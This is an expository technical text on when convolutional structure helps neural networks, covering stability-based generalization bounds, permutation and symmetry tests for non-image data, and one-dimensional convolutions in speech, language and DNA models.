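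Gradient descent cannot converge to a minimum where the loss curves too sharply. For the loss (c/2)w², a step of size η turns w into (1 − ηc)w. With η = 0.2 and curvature c = 8, the factor is −0.6 and w shrinks towards the minimum at 0. With c = 12, the factor is −1.4 and w grows in magnitude without limit. The boundary is c = 2/η, which is 10 for this step size. In neural networks, the largest curvature typically rises during training until it hovers around 2/η, which researchers call the edge of stability.

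For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the limit on curvature becomes a limit on the weights. Liang and colleagues prove that any solution below the edge satisfies

Σₖ |vₖ| ‖wₖ‖ gₖ ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2L),

where wₖ and vₖ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit k, L is the training loss and R bounds the length of the inputs. The factor gₖ is large if the unit responds to many of the training patches, and close to zero if it responds to almost none. Large weights are therefore costly for a unit with broad responses, but nearly free for a unit that responds to a single patch. A network can memorise its examples with units of the second sort.

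In a dense network the "patch" is the whole image. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) found that the guarantees for dense networks weaken as the data concentrate near the surface of a sphere, where a flat cut can separate a single point from the rest. Normalising images often puts them close to such a surface. With local connections, each unit receives only a small patch. If an image is a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in 400 dimensions, a patch of 10 of its numbers typically has a length of about 0.16. These patches cluster near the centre, where few can be separated from the others, so a unit that responds to one usually responds to many.

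For small patches in large images, the resulting bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6) with n training examples, so 64 times as much data halves it. In experiments, the gap closed faster for a local network with patches of 10 numbers, falling as n^(−0.34) when the input had 100 numbers and as n^(−0.86) when it had 400. For a dense network with only 10 inputs, it hardly fell at all. The proof gives the same rate without weight sharing, so in this theory the protection against overfitting comes from locality alone.

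Local windows do not always help. Suppose no patch is longer than 1 and every example with a non-zero label contains a patch of length exactly 1 that occurs nowhere else in the data. A unit whose weights point along that patch responds to it with 1 and to every other patch with less. If its threshold is just below 1, it outputs zero for every other patch, and its outgoing weight can be set to produce the label. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most one such unit per example can fit any labels with a largest curvature only slightly above 1 when there are many examples, so gradient descent at ordinary step sizes would be stable there. They also trained a local network on 512 inputs, each made of eight random patches of length 1, and it fitted noisy labels while the curvature stayed near the edge of stability.

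The choice of window can determine which case applies. For example, putting two zeros after each coordinate of a random point (z₁, z₂, z₃) on a sphere gives nine inputs. Windows of three adjacent inputs contain one coordinate and two zeros, so the patches lie along a line. Windows that take every third input recover the whole point, so the patches cover the sphere again.

CIFAR-10 images have a structure that favours local networks. Three of 27 directions account for 90% of the variance in their 3 by 3 colour patches, while whole images need more than 100 of 3,072. In a test with 1,024 of these images and noisy targets, a local network's error stopped near the noise level, while a dense network fitted the noise. However, a small local network had generated the targets, so the test favoured the local design.

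### Convolution-like solutions inside a dense network

One can also start a dense network at a convolutional solution and see whether training moves it away. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) did this on CIFAR-10 in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*. They trained a network with three convolutional layers of 64 channels for 150 passes through the data, without data augmentation, momentum or weight decay. It classified about 72% of test images correctly. They saved copies of its weights during training and rewrote each copy as a dense network that computed the same function. Most of each dense network's weights were zero, because they lay outside the original windows, and the rest were copies of the shared weights. They then trained each dense network for another 100 passes, leaving every weight free to change.

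An ordinary dense network of the same shape, with the usual random start, reached between 55% and 57.5% accuracy. The dense network made from an untrained convolutional network reached 62.5%, so starting with the convolutional pattern of zeros and repeated weights added at least five points. Networks converted after about 20 passes through the training data did best, ending slightly above the convolutional network they came from. Those converted near the end of training hardly changed afterward.

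The converted networks also stayed close to convolution. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that the size of the weights outside the original windows never exceeded 8% of the size of all the weights, compared with about 97% in the ordinary dense network. The weights outside the windows learned faint silhouettes of whole objects, which were useless alone but improved accuracy when combined with the local detectors. Results were similar with the Adam optimiser and with a larger network on the related CIFAR-100 photographs.

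Neyshabur asked whether a dense network could find local connections without a convolutional start. The method, β-lasso, adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight, and then removes small weights altogether. Each update has two steps:

1. θ ← θ − η(∇L + λ sign(θ))
2. θ ← 0 wherever |θ| < βλ

Here θ is the weights, η the step size, ∇L the gradient of the loss, λ the penalty strength, and β how aggressively the method removes weights. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.00001 and β = 50, a removed weight returns if its gradient is at least 0.005 in size, so the method tends to keep only connections that are consistently useful.

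The CIFAR-10 results for the network with one convolutional layer, and for its local and dense versions, were:

| Network and training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary training | 78.63% |
| Dense, penalty only (β = 0) | 82.45% |
| Dense, β-lasso (β = 50) | 85.19% |
| Local, separate weights | 85.86% |
| Convolutional | 87.05% |

After training with β-lasso, the first-layer detectors had become local. They skipped some of the pixels within their small neighbourhoods, presumably because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information. The first layer had fewer non-zero weights than the local network's first layer and only slightly more than the convolutional network's.

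The argument for removing weights is that it shortens the model's description. A model that takes B bits to write down has a test error at most about √(B/2m) above its training error, where m is the number of training examples, and zeros take few bits to describe. Neyshabur extended the bound to networks that start large and end up sparse, and found that the original size then matters only through a logarithm. Weight sharing improves the bound only if the sharing pattern is also simple to describe, so the method does not try to learn it. A convolutional network with 1.45 million 16-bit weights takes 23 million bits, so with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images the bound allows a gap of about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no guarantee at this scale.

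β-lasso contains no assumption about images, but the experiments did. Neyshabur trained on randomly altered copies of the photographs, made by a procedure designed for images, so some knowledge of their layout entered through the data. Augmentation also accounts for much of the dense network's accuracy. An earlier dense network trained without it reached 58.1%, close to the result of d'Ascoli and colleagues.

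The two experiments show that dense networks can represent good convolution-like solutions, but that ordinary training from random weights rarely finds them. Starting from a converted convolutional network or favoring few connections during training was enough to reach them without a hard constraint, and residual pathway priors later built on a similar idea. The evidence that dense networks can learn locality is much better than the evidence that they can learn weight sharing, because the converted networks started with shared weights and β-lasso did not encourage sharing. Both approaches also took a lot of computation. The dense networks in Neyshabur's comparison had about 256 million weights.

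Evidence on larger data sets comes from transformers that process an image as a sequence of square patches. In a 2025 study cited by Liang and colleagues, Feng Wang and others varied the patch size on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. At a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy rose from 68.2% with patches of 16 by 16 pixels to 81.3% with single pixels. A transformer that works on single pixels has no built-in window, so it has to learn from the data which pixels belong together. The longer sequence alone did not explain the gain. In a test at 128 by 128 pixels, stretching the coarse patches into a longer sequence added 0.1 percentage points, while cutting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels added 4.2. Liang and colleagues think smaller patches help because they have a simpler structure, but the results could also be explained by large patches losing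 fine detail.

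## Checking whether data that are not images fit a convolution

A convolution reduces the number of training examples a network needs only if the data have the structure it assumes. Photographs mostly do, but sensor logs, laboratory measurements and business records may not. A few checks can answer much of this question before tuning a network.

### Reading the axes

An axis is a direction along which the data have positions. A sound recording has one, time, and a photograph has two, height and width. The easiest check is to list the axes and ask, for each one, whether neighbouring positions are more closely related than distant ones and whether a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. A small window depends on the first property, and weight sharing depends on the second.

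| Data | Axis | Are neighbours related? | Does a pattern mean the same everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recording | Time | Yes | Yes, apart from the ends of the clip |
| Sound split into pitches | Pitch | Partly: a note's overtones lie far above it | Partly: a word survives a small change of pitch |
| DNA string | Position | Yes for short motifs, no for switches that act on distant genes | Mostly, though a motif's effect can depend on its distance from a gene |
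| Chess position | Rows and columns | Partly: rooks and bishops act across the board | No: a pawn one step from promotion is worth more than a pawn at home |
| Customer table | Columns | No | No |

The column order of a customer table is arbitrary. If the columns are age, income and postcode, a shared detector that subtracts each value from the one on its right computes income minus age in one place and postcode minus income in the next. But a table can contain a usable axis. Twelve columns of monthly spending, for example, form a time axis, and a convolution can run along them while the other columns enter the network separately.

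If the answer to both questions is no for an axis, the layer can still treat that axis as channels. A convolutional layer has separate weights for each channel, such as red, green and blue in an image, and assumes nothing about their order. The four possible letters at a DNA position can also be channels, as can the types of piece on a chess square.

### Shuffling every example in the same way

The answers in such a table are often guesses, and the permutation test checks them by experiment. The test applies the same random reordering of positions to every training and test example, then retrains the same network from scratch. The drop in accuracy shows how much the network gained from the original order.

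A dense network should show no drop because, as the previous section explained, its training does not depend on the order of the inputs.

A convolutional network depends on the order of its inputs. Rearranging the strip (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) so that its positions come in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0), with the ones three places apart. If the pair had started one place further right in the original strip, the same reordering would give (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), with the ones two places apart. After the reordering, a detector that has learned the pair in one position no longer detects it in the other, and a window two places wide never covers both ones at once.

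Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, ran the test on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, fed each MNIST digit to their networks as a sequence of 784 pixels, and *LongSpike* (2026) gives results for newer sequence models on the same task. Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, shuffled recordings of spoken words, each 2,048 values long. The GRU and S4 in the table are recurrent networks.

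| Source | Data | Network | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 88.9% | 57.3% |
| Ivan | CIFAR-10 | Dense | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Ivan | Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| Ivan | Fashion-MNIST | Dense | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Ivan | MNIST | Convolutional | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Ivan | MNIST | Dense | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | MNIST as a sequence | Convolutional | 99.0% | 97.2% |
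| Bai and colleagues | MNIST as a sequence | GRU | 96.2% | 87.3% |
| *LongSpike* | MNIST as a sequence | S4 | 99.63% | 98.70% |
| Alexander and colleagues | Spoken words | Convolutional | 59.8% | 5.5% |
| Alexander and colleagues | Spoken words | S4 | 69.6% | 9.4% |

The convolutional network beat the dense one on the original images in all three of Ivan's datasets but did slightly worse when the pixels were shuffled, so its whole advantage came from the arrangement of the pixels. Its performance drops even more when spoken-word data are shuffled, as expected, since the time axis meets both criteria.

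MNIST is too easy to show the effect of shuffling pixels well. *Novel applications of Convolutional Neural Networks in the age of Transformers* reports about 2% error for a convolutional network on fully shuffled digits, and concludes that such networks can recognise global patterns without relying on neighbouring pixels. But Ivan's dense network made only 1.4% errors on shuffled digits, so the convolutional network's low error is probably due more to the easy digits than to convolutions. One model listed in *LongSpike* even did slightly better after the shuffle, with 97.92% accuracy against 97.43% before.

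The drop in accuracy after shuffling also depends on how much of the input the network covers. Bai and colleagues used dilated convolutions, which read inputs at regular gaps, such as every fourth value. The gaps double from layer to layer until the network covers the whole sequence, so it can still combine related pixels after the shuffle. When Ivan replaced the ordinary convolutions with two dilated layers, accuracy on shuffled CIFAR-10 rose from 57.3% to 62%. A test of locality should therefore use ordinary small windows and include a dense network for comparison.

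Networks that assume less about how their input is arranged tend to lose less accuracy when it is shuffled. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) describes an image network made only of dense layers, which alternate between mixing the numbers within each patch of the picture and mixing across patches. Shuffling the order of the patches did not change its accuracy. Shuffling all the pixels in the image cut its accuracy by about 45%, because each patch then held unrelated pixels. The same shuffle cut a convolutional network's accuracy by about 75%.

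Shuffling pixels only within a limited distance shows the scale at which neighbours matter. Ivan swapped each pixel with a random one at most D pixels away, and accuracy fell quickly as D grew. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) used distance-limited swaps on ImageNet to break up the patches that a transformer receives. It found that cutting an image into patches builds more locality into the transformer than giving it each patch's position.

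The shuffle test must include retraining. *ConfuseNN* shuffles only the test data of networks that detect natural selection in genetic data. This shows which features a trained network relies on, but not whether a network trained on the shuffled order would have done just as well. Even with retraining, the shuffle test doesn't separate the two assumptions, because shuffling destroys both locality and constant meaning. Training a local network without weight sharing, as Neyshabur did on photographs, separates them.

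It is disputed whether neighbouring positions in a list of gene measurements are related. López-García, Jerez and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer learning with convolutional neural networks for cancer survival prediction*, argue that adjacent genes in a list of activity levels share no particular information. They cite a comparison on more than 30 data sets in which convolutional networks were among the worst methods and dense networks the best. *Multi-task adaptive deep sparse canonical correlation analysis for multi-omics cancer survival prediction* sorted several kinds of molecular measurement by their place on the chromosomes and gave them to a recurrent network. It then shuffled the gene order 20 times, retraining the network each time. The C-index, the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly by survival, fell by 2.8% for breast cancer, 3.9% for kidney cancer and 5.4% for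 gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Chromosome order therefore seems to carry some information, though perhaps not enough to justify a convolution.

### Measuring locality and restoring a lost order

Alexander and colleagues also make the locality question precise. They divide a sequence into halves, quarters, eighths and so on down to single positions, and use entanglement, a measure from quantum physics, to quantify how strongly each block depends on everything outside it. They prove that a certain locally connected network can predict the labels accurately if and only if all these dependencies are low. A network of width R can handle an entanglement of up to about ln R, which is 6.9 for a width of 1,000. For a random target, the entanglement grows in proportion to the block's size. The theorem covers two-class problems and networks with an unusual non-linear function, but in their experiments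 the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks also fell as entanglement rose.

A substitute that takes less computation is to add up the absolute correlations between the positions inside a block and those outside. Suppose that among four measurements, the first and third have a correlation of 0.9, as do the second and fourth, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the correlations between the two halves add up to 1.8. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, they add up to zero, so the second order suits a small window better. An algorithm that searches for such orders raised the convolutional network's accuracy on shuffled speech from 5.5% to 18%, still far short of the 59.8% it reached before shuffling. Alexander and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining gap came from patterns that recur at different moments, which their theory does not cover.

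### Testing the inputs for a symmetry

The permutation test needs a full training run for every network. One can also test the data for a symmetry without training the final network at all. *A method to challenge symmetries in data with self-supervised learning* (2021) proposed training a classifier to tell real examples from transformed ones. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, turned the idea into a score:

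1. Split the inputs at random into two equal halves. The labels are not needed.
2. Apply a random transformation from the symmetry group to each example in the second half.
3. Train a small classifier to tell untouched examples from transformed ones.
4. Measure its accuracy on fresh examples prepared in the same way.

If the inputs have the symmetry, transformed examples are as likely as the originals, so no classifier can reliably tell them apart with more than 50% accuracy. The data must contain equal numbers of each, because if 95% of the examples are real, a classifier that always predicts "real" is 95% accurate.

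The highest possible score depends on the group. If every picture is upright and the group contains the four rotations by multiples of 90°, a random rotation leaves a quarter of the pictures upright, and these are indistinguishable from the originals. The best classifier labels every upright picture as untransformed, so it is wrong on a quarter of the transformed half and scores 87.5%. In general, if the data are spread evenly over m of r possible orientations, the best score is 1 − m/(2r).

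Shifting a recording by wrapping its end round to the front leaves a seam that a classifier can learn to detect. One can avoid this by cutting windows at random offsets from longer recordings and comparing them with windows cut in the usual way.

A score near 50% is weak evidence if the test set is small. Chance typically moves the score by about 5 points with 100 test examples and by 1.6 points with 1,000. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron, 2016) reports simulations in which accuracy detects real differences less often than purpose-built statistical tests do. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas and Wasserman, 2016) proves that accuracy is about as sensitive as any test can be when the data come from two Gaussian distributions of the same shape that may differ only in their centres, but few real data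 sets are that simple.

### What the scores found and where they mislead

Lawrence and colleagues found strong asymmetry in every benchmark they tested. They then used the original, unrotated test examples to compare networks trained on the data as given, networks trained on randomly rotated copies, and equivariant networks. ModelNet40 contains 3D models of everyday objects. QM7b contains small molecules, and the task here is to predict their dipole moment (how unevenly electric charge is spread).

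| Data set | Score | Trained as given | Trained on rotated copies | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, quarter-turns | 86.9% | 98.8% correct | 97.6% correct | 98.0% correct |
| ModelNet40 | 93.9% | 78.1% correct | 62.0% correct | 60.1% correct |
| QM7b | 89.7% | error 0.100 | error 0.052 | error 0.041 |

A high score is not enough to decide whether to build in the symmetry, because building it in hurt performance badly on ModelNet40 but more than halved the error on QM7b. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether orientation helps to predict the label, as it does for a 6 and a 9. To test this, they predicted labels from orientation alone. On ModelNet40 this gave 12.5% accuracy, against 8.9% after they had scrambled the orientations. On QM7b orientation barely helped, with an error of 0.38 against 0.39. When they aligned each molecule with its dipole moment,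 the error from orientation alone fell to 0.128, and an ordinary network then beat an equivariant one. They have not yet found a threshold above which equivariance stops helping.

Training on the data as given also loses its advantage if the inputs are in other poses. The same ModelNet40 network classified only 16.9% of the test objects correctly when they were randomly rotated.

A second explanation is that small parts may have the symmetry even when whole objects do not, but this alone cannot explain the difference. On QM9, a larger set of molecules, the score was 98.3% for whole molecules and 65.9% for small neighbourhoods of atoms. But the score also fell on ModelNet40, where equivariance hurt, to 55.6% for groups of ten neighbouring points.

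The test also works for orderings, which matters for data written as lists. Other researchers had trained a language model on crystals described as lists of atoms, and found that shuffling the atoms during training made the generated crystals worse, although the order has no physical meaning. Lawrence and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell shuffled lists from the originals 95% of the time. The conventions used to make the lists had left a pattern in the order that the language model could use.

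A linear model shows when such a cue is worth keeping. Suppose the true rule is symmetric but the inputs are not. With more examples than input variables, training on all transformed copies of the examples still lowers the expected error, as making the fitted model equivariant did for symmetric inputs in the previous section. With fewer examples than variables, training on the copies can raise it. This can happen when a feature without the symmetry closely tracks the feature that determines the answer. A model trained without the copies can learn from both features, but the copies make the one without the symmetry useless.

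The score can also fail to predict the size of the gain. In their quarter-turn study, Hölzl and colleagues saw the largest gain on aircraft photographs, the least symmetric of their nine collections, and the smallest on tissue slides, the most symmetric.

A score of 50% can also mislead because the test uses only the inputs. Suppose each example is a strip of six cells with a 1 in a random cell and 0s elsewhere, and the label is yes if the 1 is in the left half. Strips shifted with wraparound have the same distribution as the originals, so the classifier scores 50%. Yet the label depends entirely on position, and a shift-invariant network can only guess it. Giving the classifier the label together with the input exposes the problem. In unshifted pairs, the label always agrees with the position of the 1. Shifted pairs keep their old label, which agrees with the new position only half the time,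 so a classifier that calls a pair "shifted" only when the two disagree is right in 75% of cases.

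## Convolutions along sequences: speech, text, DNA and time series

Speech, text, DNA and sensor readings each have one axis, time or position, along which nearby elements are usually related. Researchers have therefore run convolutions along sequences since the 1980s. Today convolutions are more often one part of a large sequence model than the whole model.

### Causal and dilated convolution

A one-dimensional convolution slides its window along a single axis. Each position holds one or more numbers, called channels. A sound sample has one channel, a DNA letter has four, and a word in a language model has a few thousand, which are learned.

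An ordinary window is centred on its output, so the output at time t also depends on the input at t + 1. That is no use to a network that has to predict the next value, because the window would already contain the answer. A causal convolution uses only the present and the past. With a window of two, it computes

y[t] = a x[t] + b x[t − 1],

and the designer puts a zero in front of the sequence so that the first output has a "past" too. With a = 1 and b = −1, the input (3, 5, 2, 7) gives (3, 2, −3, 5). During training the computer can calculate every position at once, since the whole sequence is known. When the network generates a sequence, it has to go one step at a time, because each new value becomes an input for the next.

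Small causal windows reach back slowly. A stack of ordinary layers with a window of two gains one step per layer, so it would take 1,023 layers to cover 1,024 samples. A dilated convolution reaches further by leaving regular gaps between the inputs it reads. With window k and dilation d, the layer computes

y[t] = Σᵢ f[i] x[t − d·i], for i from 0 to k − 1,

and the receptive field of a stack is 1 + (k − 1) × (the sum of all the dilations). If the window is two and the dilation doubles from 1 to 512 over ten layers, the dilations add up to 1,023 and the receptive field is 1,024 samples. At 16,000 samples per second, that is 64 milliseconds of sound.

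Doubling the dilation from layer to layer leaves no gaps in the receptive field. At each layer the signal either stays where it is or jumps back by that layer's dilation, and every whole number from 0 to 1,023 is a sum of distinct powers of two in exactly one way. For example, the sample five steps back reaches the output by jumping only at the layers with dilations 1 and 4.

Using fewer weights restricts the patterns that the network can easily learn. A single layer with a window of 1,024 has 1,024 weights for each pair of channels, while the ten dilated layers have 20 in total. If the layers were linear with one channel each, the influence of the sample five steps back would be a product of ten of those 20 weights, so the network could not set it freely. Non-linear functions and many channels loosen the restriction, but a dilated stack is still biased toward patterns that it can build up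 by doubling the window at each layer.

### Speech: what 240 milliseconds leave out

In 1989, Alexander Waibel and colleagues used causal convolutions for speech recognition in what they called time-delay neural networks. Bai and colleagues describe the basic version of their 2018 network as essentially the same design with some zeros added at the start of the sequence. To have a long memory, such a network had to be very deep or use very large windows, and neither was practical in 1989.

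Dilation and better methods for training deep networks removed that obstacle. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) generates speech one sample at a time. The network estimates a probability for each of 256 possible values of the next sample, given the previous samples, and draws one. The dilations of its layers double from 1 to 512, and this sequence is repeated several times. Three repetitions would give a receptive field of 3,070 samples, or 192 milliseconds.

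Listeners rated the naturalness of the speech from 1 to 5. In English, WaveNet scored 4.21, the best older system 3.86 and real recordings 4.55. In Mandarin, WaveNet scored 4.08, the best older system 3.79 and real recordings 4.21. Both of the convolution's assumptions hold well at this scale, since the fine structure of a vowel is local and much the same whenever the vowel occurs.

WaveNet made mistakes in patterns that span long stretches of audio. The version that read text aloud sometimes stressed the wrong words, because its receptive field was 240 milliseconds and the pitch of a sentence rises and falls over a longer time. Van den Oord and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate model that predicted pitch 200 times per second, and so covered 80 times as much time as WaveNet in the same number of steps. Without a text to read, WaveNet produced fluent strings of non-existent words,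 because its receptive field of about 300 milliseconds covered only the last two or three speech sounds. In music, even a receptive field of several seconds did not keep the genre and instruments constant from one second to the next.

*FloWaveNet* (2018) reports that the official version of WaveNet generated 172 samples per second, about 140 times slower than real time for sound at 24,000 samples per second. Some later speech models, such as Conformer, use convolution for the detail of the sound and attention for connections between distant parts.

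### Two comparisons that favoured convolution

In 2018 the usual choice for sequences was a recurrent network, which reads its input in order and keeps a running summary of it. Bai and colleagues compared a plain network of dilated causal convolutions with the two standard recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, using roughly the same number of weights for each.

In Bai and colleagues' copying test, the network receives ten digits, then a long run of zeros, and must then repeat the digits. The convolutional network got every digit right at every length they tried. The LSTM's accuracy fell below 20% before the gap reached 50 steps, and the GRU's before it reached 200. They had chosen the convolutional network's depth and dilation so that its receptive field covered the task, so the result shows that a convolutional network can use its whole window, though it retains nothing from outside it.

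The convolutional network also had a lower loss on Bach chorales (8.10 against 8.43 for the GRU) and on folk tunes (3.07 against 3.29 for the LSTM). For text, the researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a large Wikipedia collection, the convolutional network reached 45.2 and the LSTM 48.4. On a much smaller collection of news text, a carefully tuned LSTM did better, reaching 78.9 against 88.7 for the convolutional network. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks should be the natural starting point for sequences.

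For language, this advice soon went out of date because the comparison did not include the transformer, which had appeared a year earlier. By 2021 almost every major language model was a transformer that had been pretrained, meaning trained first on a large body of general text and only then on a specific task. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) tested how much of the transformers' success came from their architecture in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* They replaced the self-attention layers with convolutions, kept the size at about 230 million weights, and pretrained both kinds of network the same way.

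The table gives the accuracy of their best convolutional network minus that of the transformer, in percentage points.

| Task | Test examples | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (news sites) | 205,781 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Toxic comments (Wikipedia) | 234,564 | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 25,000 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1,800 | +4.4 | +0.1 |
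| Tweets, positive or negative | 359 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Type of question | 500 | +4.2 | +0.6 |
| Topic of news article | 120,000 for training, 7,600 for testing | +3.0 | +0.4 |

Tay and colleagues stress that convolutions won six of the seven tasks after pretraining. Some of these wins are tiny. A lead of 1.2 points on 359 tweets is about four tweets, and a lead of 0.6 points on 500 questions is three questions. There were also three convolutional variants to choose from on each task and only one transformer. The change between the two columns is more informative. In six of the seven rows, the convolution's lead shrank after both networks were pretrained on a large amount of text, as one would expect if the main benefit of convolution is to reduce the training data needed.

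All seven tasks ask for a label for one piece of text, and a few phrases are often enough to determine it. On tasks that require comparing two texts, convolution did much worse than the transformer. On MultiNLI, where the network must decide whether one sentence follows from another, convolution reached about 75% and the transformer about 84%. On SQuAD, where the network must find the answer to a question in a passage, the scores were about 70% and 90%.

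A convolution weights each input by its distance, whereas attention weights it by its content. The word in a passage that answers a question can lie at any distance from the question, so weights fixed by distance can't pick it out. When Tay and colleagues added a single layer of attention between the two texts in each MultiNLI example, accuracy rose to about 83%.

### Language models: a short window next to attention

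Some researchers kept trying to do without attention. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) combined convolutions as long as the whole text with gates, which multiply one signal by another so that the layer's effect depends on the content. It matched a GPT-style transformer with 20% fewer arithmetic operations when trained on up to 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). But most recent evidence favours adding small convolutions to models that keep their attention.

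Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, calls such additions Canon layers, after the musical form in which voices repeat one another with a delay. A transformer otherwise has only attention for moving information between tokens, even when a token needs nothing but the word before it. If h[t] is the list of numbers for token t, a Canon layer computes

h′[t] = h[t] + w₀h[t] + w₁h[t − 1] + w₂h[t − 2] + w₃h[t − 3],

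where each channel has its own four weights. This is a causal convolution with a window of four, added to the original signal, so the network gains a local route without losing any other.

On artificial tasks that each test one skill, Canon layers let transformers follow chains of references two to four times as long. On ordinary text at the scale of most university research (1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens), the gains for transformers were too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Other designs had already been relying on convolution. Mamba2, a recurrent design that many people saw as a rival to the transformer, contains a short convolution, and when Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba2 did no better than a much simpler recurrent design.

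Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) repeated the comparison at a larger scale, with 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one to two trillion tokens. The learning rate was tuned for both the plain and the modified models. In every setting, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score on 13 standard tests than the best run without them. At 8 billion weights, the layers raised the average from 66.9 to 67.7, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.6 to 62.4. The modified model reached the plain model's final MMLU score with 25% fewer tokens at 1.3 billion weights, 32% fewer at 3 billion and about 28% fewer at 8 billion, so the saving did not steadily decline as the models grew. The extra layers add at most 0.15% to the number of weights and 2.1 to 3.3% to the time of a training step.

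The modified transformers also applied their position signal to only a quarter of the channels, so the gain comes from both changes together. The gain is also modest compared with the effect of the training text. Nvidia found a seven-point difference between two text collections on a similar average.

The same runs show that local mixing cannot replace the ability to recall details from far back in a text. Allen-Zhu included three families of recurrent models, all with short convolutions, which compress the past into a memory of fixed size. On the 13 standard tests, nearly all of these models matched or beat the plain transformer. Allen-Zhu then gave each model five sentences of the form "this person was born in that year", with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and asked for the first person's year. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time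 and the recurrent models between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best recurrent model at 8 billion weights was right 68% of the time, and both transformers were right more than 97% of the time.

Canon layers improved this kind of recall in models with attention. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, tested with 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 93.1%. This is plausibly because a name usually spans several tokens, which a local layer can join into one item for attention to look up. The open models Inkling (975 billion weights) and Marin (535 billion) have since adopted short convolutions.

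### DNA: convolution alone on short stretches

In DNA, a small window suits the short motifs where proteins attach, which are typically about ten letters long. It does not suit switches that can lie hundreds of thousands of letters from the genes they act on. Causal windows also fit DNA poorly. *Transformer models in genomics* points out that the letters on both sides of a position carry information, as do both strands of the molecule.

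Bo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Convolution Architecture in the Realm of DNA Foundation Models*, tested how well convolution alone works on DNA. Their network, ConvNova, uses dilated windows of nine letters that extend in both directions, and gates that can suppress irrelevant stretches. They pretrained it on the human genome to fill in a hidden tenth of the letters. The version with 1.7 million weights matched or beat a transformer with 500 million on 13 of 18 tasks. On all ten tasks that concern histone marks (chemical tags on the proteins that DNA winds around), it was the best of the five models compared.

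ConvNova scored lower than the same transformer on splice sites, the points where the cell cuts and rejoins a gene's message (96.3 against 98.2). The transformer was pretrained on many species and ConvNova on only one, so the difference may not be due to the architecture.

Part of ConvNova's lead comes from matching its window to the task. The scores below are out of 100. The strongest competitor on these four marks is Caduceus, a recurrent model of about the same size.

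| Histone mark | ConvNova, window covers 15% of input | ConvNova, window covers all of it | Caduceus |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3K4me2 | 57.5 | 53.7 | 49.9 |
| H3K4me3 | 67.2 | 60.2 | 56.7 |
| H3K14ac | 70.7 | 66.2 | 60.8 |
| H3K9ac | 65.5 | 68.1 | 63.3 |

For the first three marks, a network with a narrower window did better, as a correct locality assumption would predict. Two of these marks, H3K4me3 and H3K14ac, cluster tightly around the starts of genes. H3K9ac is spread more evenly along genes, and there the wider window did better. ConvNova beat Caduceus with either window, but on H3K4me3 about two-thirds of its lead came from using the narrower one.

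Bo and colleagues also compared dilation with downsampling, which widens the receptive field by shortening the sequence, as pooling does. On splice sites, the downsampling version scored 45.7 and the dilated version 96.5. A splice site depends on exact letters, so a coarser sequence might lose it. However, they trained each design only once, and the best current model of gene regulation does use downsampling.

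Simple convolutional networks without any pretraining remain a useful check on newer models. One with 264,000 weights scored 87.2% on recognising human regulatory DNA, against 87.3% for the pretrained ConvNova, but only 74.4% against 90.0% on another collection of regulatory sequences. *JanusDNA* (2025), a hybrid of attention and a recurrent design, had the best score on only three of the eight tasks in that benchmark, though it was close to the best on the others.

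### DNA: mixed models for long stretches

Models that process much longer stretches of DNA combine convolutions with attention. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a model trained on 9 trillion DNA letters that can process a million at a time. It predicts the effects of mutations, including ones in the breast cancer gene BRCA1, without being trained to do so.

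*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that alternates causal convolutions with windows of about 7 letters, about 128 letters and the whole sequence, and adds five attention layers. All the convolutions are gated.

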